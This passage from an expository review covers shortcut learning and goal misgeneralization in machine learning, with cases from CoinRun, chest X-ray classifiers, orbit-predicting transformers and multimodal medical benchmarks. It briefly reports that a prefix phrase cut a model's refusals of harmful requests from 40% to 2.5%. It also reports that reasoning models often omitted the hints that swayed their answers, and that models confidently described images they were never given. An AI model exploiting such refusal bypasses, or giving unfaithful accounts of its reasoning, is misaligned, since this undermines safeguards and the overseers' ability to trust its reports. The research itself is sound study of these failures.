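The same ambiguity arises in reinforcement learning, where training adjusts a program, called an agent, to choose actions that earn more of a numerical reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for measuring how well agents handle levels not used in training. The agent starts at the far left of a level, has to avoid obstacles, and gets its only reward for collecting a coin at the far right.

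Collecting the coin and reaching the right-hand end both fit this game as goals. They coincide on every training level and every new level of the same kind, so they are observationally equivalent, like shape and position in the pictures of stars and moons. The game was designed for testing agents on unseen levels, but these tests cannot show which goal the agent learned.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on video game levels where the coin was always at the end. When researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level. The paper distinguishes this from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Here the agent could still run, jump and avoid obstacles, but it used these skills to reach the wrong place. "Goal" describes the agent's behaviour across levels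 and doesn't imply that the agent has any idea of a coin or an end.

The score is a poor guide to this failure. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels did not seek out the randomly placed coin and would run past it. It still collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, in most cases probably because the coin happened to be on its way. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, and the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

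More varied training largely solves the problem. The more often researchers placed the coin at random during training, the less often agents ran past it. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level during training was enough for the agent to collect it anywhere in later tests. This fix is easy, but someone must first realise that the coin's position matters, and a designer who thinks of the game as "get the coin at the end" has no particular reason to move it.

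### The tanks that probably never were

The most popular example of a shortcut is a story that is not good evidence. In the story, the army trained a neural network to spot tanks among trees. It seemed to work perfectly until someone noticed that the photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. In other versions, it learned to recognize the time of day or the way the film was developed.

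Nobody has found a report of the tank experiment. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* investigates the story and concludes that it probably never happened, and *Detecting Tanks* quotes a version printed in 1992 that already calls it a "legend". Something like it may have happened, but nobody can check what the network used without the photographs, a score or a second test. The same problem appears in cases that are documented.

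### How common is the problem?

Researchers usually write about a model because they found something wrong with it, so the published cases show that the problem exists but not how common it is. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* adds cases from well outside medicine. In one, a model that predicted product quality in sheet metal manufacturing relied on production speed instead of the forces applied to the metal. Delzer and Bender call spurious correlations common across popular datasets, but their evidence is also a list of examples.

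DeGrave and colleagues cite six publications whose COVID-19 networks learned from data assembled in the same risky way, so these cases are closer to one repeated mistake than to six independent discoveries.

A few studies report negative results along with positive ones, which makes them more useful for judging how common the problem is. Zech and colleagues made five comparisons between performance at the hospitals where a model was trained and performance elsewhere, and found a significant drop in three. In the other two, the outside data came from the Indiana collection, which was so small that they could have missed a moderate drop.

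*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports an audit of COVID-19 X-ray collections using networks built to detect specific shortcuts. If such a network can separate the images with COVID-19 from those without, the collection contains that shortcut. The audit found shortcuts based on sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This suggests that careful collection helps. But DeGrave and colleagues combined Spanish COVID-19 images from one of those three, BIMCV, with images from an older Spanish collection, and found that the combined dataset allowed shortcuts. A negative audit result therefore covers only the shortcuts the auditors tested for, and only the collection as they used it.

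These figures cannot be combined into a rate, because one study counts comparisons between hospitals, another counts collections, and none sampled models at random. They could also overstate how common the problem is, because the published cases are mainly failures, or understate it, because some shortcuts go undetected. Estimating the rate would require testing a random sample of models in use for the same broad list of shortcuts.

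There is indirect evidence that the problem is serious in at least one field, radiology. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a systematic review, conducted a year into the pandemic, that found a lack of clinically viable radiological models for COVID-19. The paper names shortcut learning as a major reason, though this is a judgement about the cause rather than a measurement.

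### How researchers found the wrong features

In each of the documented cases, someone changed the test, and the change depended on knowledge that the overall held-out score did not contain.

| Case | Change to the test | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Images from Indiana, altered pneumonia rates | Which hospital each image came from |
| COVID-19 | Images from Spain, swapped markers | How the data had been assembled |
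| Melanoma | The same moles with and without ink | That ink might matter |
| Speech | Recordings without the speech | What had happened with the Pitt corpus |
| CoinRun | A moved coin | Which goal the designers intended |

Only the pneumonia and COVID-19 studies used data from other institutions. For the tests on moles and CoinRun, researchers took new photographs and made new levels, while Jouaiti and Ma needed only the original recordings. The original held-out data in the pneumonia study also showed signs of the problem, because the combined AUC was higher than the AUC at either hospital. Anyone could have found this by calculating the AUC for each hospital separately, but only with a record of where each image came from.

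Most of these tests checked for a specific suspected cue, such as ink or the hospital. The test with silent recordings instead removed the relevant part of the input and checked whether anything predictive was left. According to Jouaiti and Ma, other researchers did the same with X-rays by covering the lungs, and some COVID-19 classifiers performed no worse. Researchers don't have to guess the cue for this kind of test, but they do have to know where the relevant features are and be able to remove them. This is easy with speech in a recording, but much harder when the relevant and irrelevant features are in the same pixels, as they are when one hospital's scanner gives the whole lung a slightly different contrast.

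## Do large pretrained models escape the problem?

Most of the models in these cases learned one task from one collection of examples. Developers now often begin with a foundation model, a large model pretrained on huge and varied data. A language model, for instance, learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text from all over the internet, and a multimodal model also takes images as input. Developers can then fine-tune the model for a task, or users can describe the task in words.

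### Why broad data should help

A shortcut that works at one hospital often fails at another, so relying on it improves a model's accuracy less when the training data come from many sources. In the skin lesion example, the watermark stops predicting the diagnosis better than the lesion itself once enough photographs come from a clinic that prints it at random. Internet data come from so many sources that few accidental correlations can hold in all of them.

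There is some evidence that large pretrained models escape the problem. Researchers have often found that models with higher accuracy on ordinary test data also do better on shifted data. In the experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, the pretrained network BiT had a much bigger lead over ResNet-50 on ObjectNet and pixelated pictures than on ordinary ones, though BiT was also the larger network. A pretrained forecasting model did well on the sine wave that Aguilar and colleagues used, but not on their polynomial. Large models also solve problems that people wrote after the models' training ended, so they can't have memorised the answers.

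But a flexible model doesn't have to use the same rule everywhere. Suppose half the lesion photographs come from each clinic and the model can tell the clinics apart. It can then follow the watermark at the first clinic, with 95% accuracy, and the shape at the second, with 90% accuracy. Its average accuracy is 92.5%, compared with 90% for following the shape at both. Training on both clinics therefore still rewards the shortcut. The network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise hospitals shows how easily a model can tell sources apart. New problems don't rule out shortcuts either. Every test level in CoinRun was new, and the agent still ran past the coin.

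### A model that predicts orbits

Johannes Kepler discovered that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This lets us predict where a planet will be, but not what force acts on it. Isaac Newton's laws explain the ellipses and also let us calculate the forces. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that had learned to predict orbits had also learned Newton's mechanics.

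They simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position from these records. It predicted extremely well on solar systems that were not in its training data. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of assuming the planet stays where it is.

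In Newtonian mechanics, how bodies move next depends on their state, which consists of their masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If a model organises its inputs by state, it should generalise by state when it learns a new task from a few examples. Vafa and colleagues tested this with what they call an inductive bias probe, which had four steps for the orbits.

1. Make up 100 small tasks, each with 100 examples, in which the right answer depends only on the state.
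2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each task.
3. Give all the copies the same new inputs, and measure how similar their predictions are for each pair of inputs.
4. Repeat this with a reference model that receives the true state directly, and compare the results.

The orbit model should give similar predictions for inputs that the reference model treats alike. Instead, it often gave different predictions for very similar states, and it also gave similar predictions for very different ones.

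The probe is easier to follow in a second experiment, where an agent moves along a line with five positions. It starts at position 1 and at each step moves left, moves right or stays. "Right, right, left" and "stay, right" both end at position 2, so a model that tracks position should treat them alike in any task that depends only on position. One score measures how consistently the copies give the same answer for the same position, and another measures how well they distinguish different positions. On both scales, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, although its top-ranked next move was always legal.

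Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason using the board game Othello, in which different boards can allow exactly the same next moves. The transformer distinguished such boards less well (0.46) than boards that allow different moves (0.63). It was trained to predict the next move, and differences between boards matter little for that task if the legal moves are the same.

However, the probe can miss things a model has learned. On Othello, the pretrained transformer scored no better than one that had never seen a game. But when Vafa and colleagues trained both to judge which player had more pieces, the pretrained transformer was right 96% of the time and the other 75%. Pretraining had evidently taught it something useful about the board.

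### Laws of gravity that change with the sample

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the orbit model on true forces to test whether it could predict the force between a planet and the sun. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find what law the model's predictions followed. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and three of the five did not contain the distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when the predictions came from a simple method that was given the true state.

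They tried a smaller version of the test on three commercial language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the size of the force at the other 440. Most of the results were poor. This is weak evidence about how much physics the models have learned, because the test covered only five solar systems and the instructions did not identify the numbers as forces.

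Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit model's design was at fault. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. Before training, neighbouring bins are no more related to the network than bins at opposite ends of the solar system, so it has to learn which are close together. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly, which matters because a model can't work out gravity without working out distances. In their experiments, once data were plentiful, adding more improved the map of positions only slowly, while using 128 bins instead of 7,000 improved it dramatically.

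They then trained transformers on plain coordinates, with noise added to make the predictions more stable, and varied how many past positions each model could use. To see what the models had learned, they measured how well a weighted sum of a model's internal values could reproduce a given quantity, with 1 meaning a perfect fit.

| Past positions available | Fit to the force | Fit to the shape of the ellipse |
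|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

So a general-purpose network can learn something like Newton's law. But the model given 100 positions predicted orbits better, because a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two points. Anyone choosing by prediction scores would have picked that model. Liu and colleagues limited the other model to two positions because they already knew that, in Newton's mechanics, the next position depends only on the present and previous ones.

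All the simulated planets move in ellipses, so the ellipse isn't a spurious correlation here. Someone who only wants to predict such orbits has no reason to prefer a model based on forces. The difference would matter for a planet that a second large body pulls off its ellipse.

### Sentence patterns as cues

Models can also learn shortcuts specific to language. "Where is Paris located?" has a typical sequence of parts of speech, which a model may associate with questions about geography. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) gives an example in which a model still answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence but no meaning.

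To test this in a controlled setting, they fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 facts. Each kind of fact, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work, always came in its own sentence pattern. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of the facts correctly in the usual pattern but only 40% in a pattern borrowed from another kind of fact. When antonyms reversed the meaning of the usual sentence, the model still gave the original answer 93% of the time. With random words in the same pattern, it gave that answer only 13% of the time, so the pattern wasn't enough by itself. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, dropped similarly between patterns, from 93% to 42%.

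The data was designed to have a perfect link between pattern and subject, so the experiment doesn't show how often models learn such shortcuts from ordinary text. It does show that a model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens can still learn one during fine-tuning.

The evidence on finished models is less clear. Shaib and colleagues reworded instructions from a public training collection and asked models to judge the sentiment of short messages. When the instructions contained synonyms, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 was 85% accurate with familiar patterns and 48% accurate with unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o's accuracy was 69% and 36%. But they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with it and as unfamiliar if it had not, so a model that was merely inconsistent would probably also do worse with the unfamiliar patterns. They also call the GPT-4o result speculative, because they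 don't know whether OpenAI trained the model on this collection.

Sentence patterns can also affect safety. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests as originally written, but only 2.5% when a phrase typical of reasoning exercises came first. Putting a phrase from mathematics exercises there instead raised refusals to 48%.

### Answering questions about missing images

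The clearest evidence about current models comes from medical questions that include an image. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from questions published by two medical journals. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 81% to 68% on the questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and from 87% to 83% on those from *JAMA*. The model's correct answers without images don't necessarily reflect a shortcut, since the text describes the patient and a doctor could also settle some cases from the description.

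Gu and colleagues used 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 66% with the images and 38% without them. When they replaced all four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the images fell to 20%. So its advantage over guessing without the images had come from the original set of options. It may have seen the questions in training, or the usual way of choosing wrong options may reveal the right one.

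*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on six benchmarks. Without the images or videos, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. This measure exaggerates the problem somewhat because guessing also earns points. On a test with four options, a model that scores 80% with the images would keep almost a third of that score by guessing without them.

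Their most striking result does not have this weakness. They fine-tuned a small text-only language model on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out test questions, it beat all the frontier multimodal models and scored more than ten percentage points above the average radiologist. The base model was a year older than the benchmark, so its pretraining is unlikely to have included the answers.

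A high score without images shows that the test permits a shortcut, but a multimodal model may not take it when the image is there. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* by keeping each yes-or-no question and swapping the X-ray for another patient's. A model that read X-rays perfectly would keep all its correct answers if the second patient had the same diagnosis, and change all of them if the second patient had the opposite one.

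| Model | Correct answers changed, same diagnosis | Correct answers changed, opposite diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22% | 54% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 24% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 26% | 48% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 14% | 15% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

The first three models clearly use the image, although about half of their correct answers stay the same when they should change. Mistral's answers change about equally often whether or not they should, so they do not follow the diagnosis. LLaVA-Med answers yes to everything.

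Ordinary accuracy hid some of these differences. Across all 2,548 questions, a language model without access to the images scored 55%, more than Mistral or LLaVA-Med. Because it nearly always answered yes, it scored 92% on the part of the test in which every finding was present, higher than the multimodal models that do use the image. On 200 balanced cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the models scored between 50% and 73%. Lotfinia and colleagues tested only models with public weights, so their figures may not apply to the strongest commercial models.

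Gu and colleagues did a similar swap with GPT-5 on 40 questions, choosing each new image so that one of the wrong options became correct. Accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. That is still well above the 20% expected from guessing, so GPT-5 must have used many of the new images, though Gu and colleagues take the drop as a sign of brittleness. They acknowledge that some of the new images may also have been harder to read. They report that newer models do better than older ones even under their stricter tests, though the gains are modest.

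Test makers can remove many of these cues. On *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a benchmark of CT and MRI scans, models without the images score about 25% on multiple-choice questions, the rate expected from guessing. *MedQA-MM* (2026) reports that a panel of open models averaged 63% accuracy with images and 54% with text alone on six existing datasets. On a set of 1,000 questions designed to offer fewer shortcuts, accuracy with text alone was 5%.

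Confirming that no cue remains is harder. Testers often look for questions that don't need an image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did markedly worse under this instruction than when they left out the image without saying so. A question that a model gets wrong in this test may therefore still be answerable from the text.

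### When nobody knows the training data

People who train a small network can make sure that the test examples played no part in building it. Outsiders usually don't know what data a large pretrained model was trained on, and many benchmarks are public. Gu and colleagues point out that a model may have memorised test questions without anyone intending it. Asadi and colleagues found that mentioning a benchmark's name significantly improved models' accuracy. They attribute this to what the models had learned about the datasets during training, including leaked test questions.

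Even modest contamination can matter. Suppose a model's true accuracy on new questions is 60%, but it has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. Its expected score is

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%

A larger test would not reveal the extra eight points if the same share of its questions had leaked. Keeping the questions private or writing new ones after training would remove this error, but a model can still use a shortcut on a test with no leaked answers, as the small model on ReXVQA shows.

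It is also less clear what a held-out test should represent. With the X-ray networks, one could at least ask whether the next patient came from the same hospitals as the training images. A language model learns from internet text, but people then use it on contracts, scans or computer programs, often with instructions that nobody has written before. Testing it on a random sample of its training text would give little evidence of its accuracy on these tasks, and there is seldom a list of future tasks to sample from instead.

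The scoring rule can matter as much as the questions. On the 175 questions that needed an image, GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the image, far below chance, because it often refused to answer. Gu and colleagues suggest that refusing may be the more appropriate behaviour. GPT-4o ranks last when refusals count as errors, but it could rank first under a rule that penalises unfounded answers.

### Can a model verify itself by giving reasons?

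Unlike an X-ray classifier, a language model can describe how it reached an answer, and many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. These explanations are outputs of the same model, just as the answer is, and they can be convincing without accurately describing what the model relied on.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was present, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from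 early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones. The method only works for cues the experimenter has planted.

The tests without images provide another check, because a description of a missing image cannot be a record of what the model saw. Asadi and colleagues asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models about images they had not supplied. On average, the models confidently described visual details in more than 60% of cases. On the benchmarks, their reasoning about missing images looked no different from their reasoning about real ones. Even the small text-only model wrote explanations of X-rays that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

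Some researchers have built detectors that estimate whether a model's chain of reasoning reflects what produced its answer. In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) tested six kinds of detector on 14,996 chains of reasoning from eight families of models. Every existing detector lost at least 0.15 in AUC when they applied it to a new subject, model or language. For one detector, changing the language reduced the AUC from 0.77 to 0.48, no better than chance. Over 80% of the instability in the verdicts came from the random seed rather than from these changes. Combining four runs of a detector helped nearly as much as their new method, which met its guarantees only by withholding a verdict on 51% of the chains.

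Mohammad and colleagues also prove a more basic limit on detectors that change the question or the reasoning and observe how the answer changes. If two models respond identically to every such change, no detector of this kind can tell them apart, even if only one of them uses its stated reasoning. This is the same problem of observational equivalence, applied to explanations instead of labels. A wider range of changes may separate the two models, but agreement on the changes already tried can't prove that the reasoning is genuine.

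A model's stated reasons can still be useful. If a model writes that it used a hint, the user learns of a possible problem and can test for it by removing the hint. If the model doesn't mention the hint, that is much weaker evidence that it ignored the hint. People have the same limitation, since the questioners in Berlin did not notice their own head movements.

### Outputs that can be checked one by one

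In some tasks, people can check each answer directly, so they don't need to know what the model relied on. Suppose a user asks a model for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, and it answers 83 and 97. Multiplying them confirms the answer, whether the model calculated it, remembered it or found it through an accidental pattern in its training data.

Formal proofs extend this to difficult mathematics. A person or a model writes each step of the proof in a precise language, and a comparatively simple program checks that it follows from the axioms and earlier results. If the checker works correctly, any proof that passes is valid. A model that finds valid proofs by a strange shortcut is therefore still useful, and its failures only waste time, since the checker rejects them.

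The check covers only the formal statement. Someone still has to make sure that this statement expresses the intended theorem, because a mistake in translation can produce a valid proof of the wrong claim. A successful check also doesn't establish that the model will prove the next theorem, so the exception applies to individual outputs and not to the model's general ability.

Computer programs are an intermediate case. Developers can test a program that a model has written, but the tests cover only some possible inputs, and the program may fail on others. A diagnosis from an X-ray usually has no independent check that is both quick and conclusive. A biopsy or the later course of the illness may show whether the diagnosis was correct, but if doctors had to wait for that in every case, they would have little use for the model's answer.

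## How far can tests on new data settle a concrete case?

When nobody can check each answer, as with a diagnosis from an X-ray, people have to test the model on something other than the original held-out examples. Such tests have exposed many shortcuts, but designing one takes knowledge that the original data don't contain.

### Why a concrete task is hard to check

Someone first has to decide which features are relevant to the task. Teney and colleagues use the term "underspecification gap" for the difference between the information in a dataset and the information a model needs to do the task as desired.

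Experts can't always say which relationships a model should use. In the genetic models of eye pressure that D'Amour and colleagues studied, it is hard to tell which variants affect the eye and which only accompany those that do, so a geneticist can't give the tester a list of the right variants.

Even when the relevant features are known, nobody has a list of the shortcuts. A collection of X-rays comes with diagnoses, but seldom with notes on every marker, scanner setting and posture that correlates with the diagnoses. The cases that would expose a shortcut are also rare. If the shortcut and the relevant features point to different answers in one case in 1,000, a random sample needs about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of containing one, and the model's mistake on it would look like any other mistake. If the collection process never produces such a case, more data from the same process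 won't expose the shortcut.

### Does someone have to judge?

Software can at least list possible shortcuts. In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023) train a network that compresses each image into 10 or 32 numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. Training encourages each number to represent a separate property, such as brightness or orientation. The researchers rank the numbers by how strongly they are linked to the label, then vary one at a time and look at what changes in the reconstructed image.

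In a collection of lemon photographs, one of the highest-ranked numbers controlled the zoom. Bad lemons tended to be photographed from closer up than good ones, and the researchers believe nobody had reported this shortcut before. In a set of COVID-19 X-rays, a high-ranked number controlled the patient's position, and in a collection of genuine and faked speech, one controlled the silence at the start. In all six collections they tested, at least one of the three highest-ranked numbers controlled a shortcut.

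But the ranking doesn't separate shortcuts from relevant features. A number that controlled brown patches on a lemon could rank as high as one that controlled the zoom. Müller and colleagues therefore argue that a person must make the final decision. Deciding whether a correlation is valid may require knowledge of the world beyond the dataset and the task. Machine learning models learn relations between inputs and outputs from statistics alone and have hardly any such knowledge.

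The argument shows that the decision needs knowledge from outside the dataset, but not that a human must make it. A large language model trained on a lot of text about fruit could probably identify zoom as irrelevant to a lemon's quality. But someone would still have to tell it what the classifier is for, and its answer would also need checking.

A human judge can also be misled. In the COVID-19 images, the number that controlled the patient's position also changed the look of the lungs, so the judge saw a shortcut and a possible sign of disease change together. The method also misses anything the network doesn't reconstruct. This could include fine details, since the images were only 128 by 128 pixels.

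### Testing a stated expectation

D'Amour and colleagues treat a stress test as an attempt to falsify a "contract", an explicit statement of how the model should behave. The held-out test checks only the contract that the model will be about as accurate on further examples from the training distribution. A contract that the diagnosis does not depend on the make of the scanner needs a different test. They describe three types of stress test: scores by subgroup, scores on shifted data and comparisons of paired inputs. Medical researchers also often test a model at a second institution, or cover the part of the image that should matter.

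| Test | What people must add to the original data | What a bad result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Scores by subgroup | A record of each case's group | The model does worse on that group |
| Scores on shifted data | Labelled cases that differ in a chosen way | Accuracy depends on what changed |
| Paired inputs | Altered copies, and a judgement about whether the right answer changes | The model responds to the altered property |
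| External validation | Labelled cases from a second source | Accuracy does not carry over to that source |
| Covered region | A judgement about where the relevant features are | Something outside that region predicts the label |

**Subgroups.** *Waterbirds* is a standard set of bird pictures in which most waterbirds appear on water. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) reports that a network given standard training on it classified the training examples in every group perfectly, but did badly on new pictures of waterbirds on land. Subgroup scores are therefore useful only on examples the model hasn't trained on. Even then, a low score doesn't identify the cause. The most obvious explanation here is that the network relied on the background, but it may also have seen too few waterbirds on land, since they are rare in the training set.

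Testers can shift the data by distorting the inputs, using a different instrument or changing how the data are collected. The effect is easiest to interpret in an artificial dataset of handwritten digits coloured red or green, described in *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022). In training, the digit's shape matches the label in 75% of the pictures and its colour in 85%. In the test pictures, colour matches in only 10%. A model that goes by shape should score about 75% on both sets, while a model that goes by colour should drop from 85% to 10%. An ordinary network scored 86.4% in training and 14.5% on the test pictures, so it had clearly relied on colour. Results on real data are rarely this easy to interpret, because the new images may also be harder to classify.

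**Paired inputs.** Tests on inputs that differ in one property, like the moles with and without ink, give the best evidence about a single feature. But the alteration itself can affect the result. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the area that a radiologist had marked in each of 452 chest X-rays. Because a black rectangle might change the answer whatever it covers, they also blacked out a rectangle of the same size elsewhere, either in the farthest corner of the image or at the mirrored position on the other side of the chest. Their score is the share of answers that change when the marked area is hidden, minus the share that change when the other area is hidden. The mirrored position is the stricter comparison, since a corner may contain little but background.

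### A second hospital

External validation means testing a finished model on cases from a source that supplied none of its training data. *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* compares four types of network trained on either COVIDx, the collection that computer scientists assembled, or BIMCV, the Valencia region's collection. In one experiment, the researchers masked everything outside the lungs before training and testing. The table gives the share of COVID-19 cases that the networks found.

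| Trained on | Tested on COVIDx | Tested on BIMCV |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 80–87% | 43–71% |
| BIMCV | 57–69% | 56–71% |

The drop in the first row is weak evidence of a shortcut by itself, although it looks like a typical failed external test. Even networks trained on BIMCV found only 56% to 71% of its cases, so its images may simply be difficult. The COVIDx column is more informative. Networks trained on COVIDx found many more of its cases than networks trained on other collections did, which suggests that the COVIDx networks had learned something specific to that collection.

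The masking removed every marker, arrow and line of text outside the lungs, yet the networks trained on COVIDx scored the same as before. The researchers conclude that the remaining bias came from overall differences in the images, such as contrast and noise. A tester who suspected only the markers would have removed them and wrongly concluded that the data were free of bias.

A model can also do well in external validation by using a shortcut that is present in both hospitals' data. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, cropping the training images to the lungs made models slightly worse on patients from a British hospital centre. The researchers suggest that the models could no longer use shortcuts such as annotations on the X-rays. If that is right, such shortcuts still helped at this centre, and a good score there would not have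 been evidence that a model wasn't using them.

### Covering the lungs

Sadre, Sundaram and colleagues (2021), in *Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening*, hid the lungs in COVIDx images and tested whether five networks could still sort them into COVID-19, other pneumonia and no pneumonia. They trained and tested each network separately on the original images and on altered versions. These are the results for ResNet-50.

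| Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 93.3% |
| Only the lungs visible | 91.7% |
| Lungs cut out along their outline | 92.7% |
| Lungs covered by rectangles | 89.7% |

Each accuracy is the average of the rates for the three classes, so guessing would score about 33%. Across the five networks, cutting out the lungs reduced accuracy by at most 4.4 percentage points, and covering them with rectangles reduced it by 3.6 to 10 points.

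The rectangles matter because the outline of a cut-out lung still shows the lung's shape. *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients* adds that pneumonia blurs the borders of the lungs, so the software that draws the outline may fail more often on ill patients, and the shape of the hole could then reveal the diagnosis. In that study, using rectangles instead did not significantly change the results for BIMCV.

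Sadre and colleagues retrained the networks for each version, so their experiment shows that the collection contains cues outside the lungs, but not that a network trained on whole images uses them. *Mask of Truth* comes closer to showing this because it trained models on whole chest X-rays from another collection and only then covered parts of the test images. For every condition tested, the models did better on images without lungs than on images with only lungs. This is no sign of a shortcut for an enlarged heart, which doctors do not look for in the lungs, but it is much more worrying for pneumonia, which is an infection of the lungs.

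The opposite result would not have shown that the models relied on signs of disease. If a pneumonia model fails completely when the lungs are covered, it depends on something in that region, but not necessarily on a sign of disease. Passing a test rules out only the shortcuts that the test varied, and only within the range tested. The result also applies only to the trained model that was tested, because copies trained with other random seeds can behave differently in stress tests.

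### Learning from several environments

People can also use a second source of data during training. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine photographs of cows and camels from two countries. In one country 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in the other 90% do. The link between cows and grass therefore varies between the countries, while the cows themselves look the same in both. Researchers usually shuffle all their data together before training, which destroys this evidence that grass is the less stable cue.

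Invariant risk minimisation keeps the sources, called environments, separate. It divides the model into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Write Rₑ(w, Φ) for the average loss in environment e. Training then has to

minimise R₁(w, Φ) + R₂(w, Φ) + … , on condition that, given the features Φ, no other classifier has a lower loss than w in any environment.

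In the coloured digits, the training pictures come from two environments. Shape matches the label in 75% of the pictures in both, so a classifier that uses shape should be equally confident in both, and a single one can be the best for both. Colour matches the label in 80% of the pictures in one environment and 90% in the other. A classifier that uses colour should therefore be more confident in the second, so no single one is best for both, and the condition rules colour out. Ignoring colour lowers the model's training accuracy by about ten percentage points.

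Checking the condition exactly would mean solving a new training problem for each environment at every step. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the classifier with multiplication by a single number w, fixed at 1, and minimise the sum over all environments of

Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²

The slope is zero when making all the predictions slightly stronger or weaker would not reduce the loss in that environment. λ sets how much having a zero slope counts compared with accuracy.

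One limit of the method is that it can discard only correlations that vary between the training environments. If two clinics print the watermark on images of malignant lesions equally often, nothing in the method favors the lesion's shape over the watermark.

- Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show that classification is harder when the relevant features determine the label completely, as they do in most datasets that people label by hand. In their example, many classifiers that also give some weight to the spurious feature make no errors in any training environment, so they all meet the condition when loss simply counts errors. Adding more environments, even infinitely many, doesn't remove them.
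- *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a model that nearly meets the practical version of the condition and matches the ideal solution on almost all the training data. If the new environment is far enough from the training ones, the model behaves there like an ordinarily trained one on most inputs.

### When nobody recorded the environments

Many datasets do not record where each example came from, so several methods try to infer the environments from the inputs and labels. Lin and colleagues prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. Their example uses two ways of producing coloured digits, each with two environments of equal size. The table shows how often each feature matches the label.

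| | First environment | Second environment | Both mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape is relevant: shape matches | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Shape is relevant: colour matches | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Colour is relevant: shape matches | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Colour is relevant: colour matches | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Once mixed, the two datasets are identical. In each, both shape and colour match the label in 63.75% of the examples, only shape in 11.25%, only colour in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%. No method can determine from the mixture alone which feature was stable. Lin and colleagues prove that an alternative of this kind exists for any such mixture, not only for digits. If the environments are recorded, the table shows which feature was stable.

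They also built both datasets, trained models on them, and tested the models on pictures in which the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Training method | Environments recorded? | Test accuracy, shape relevant | Test accuracy, colour relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| EIIL, which infers the environments | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |

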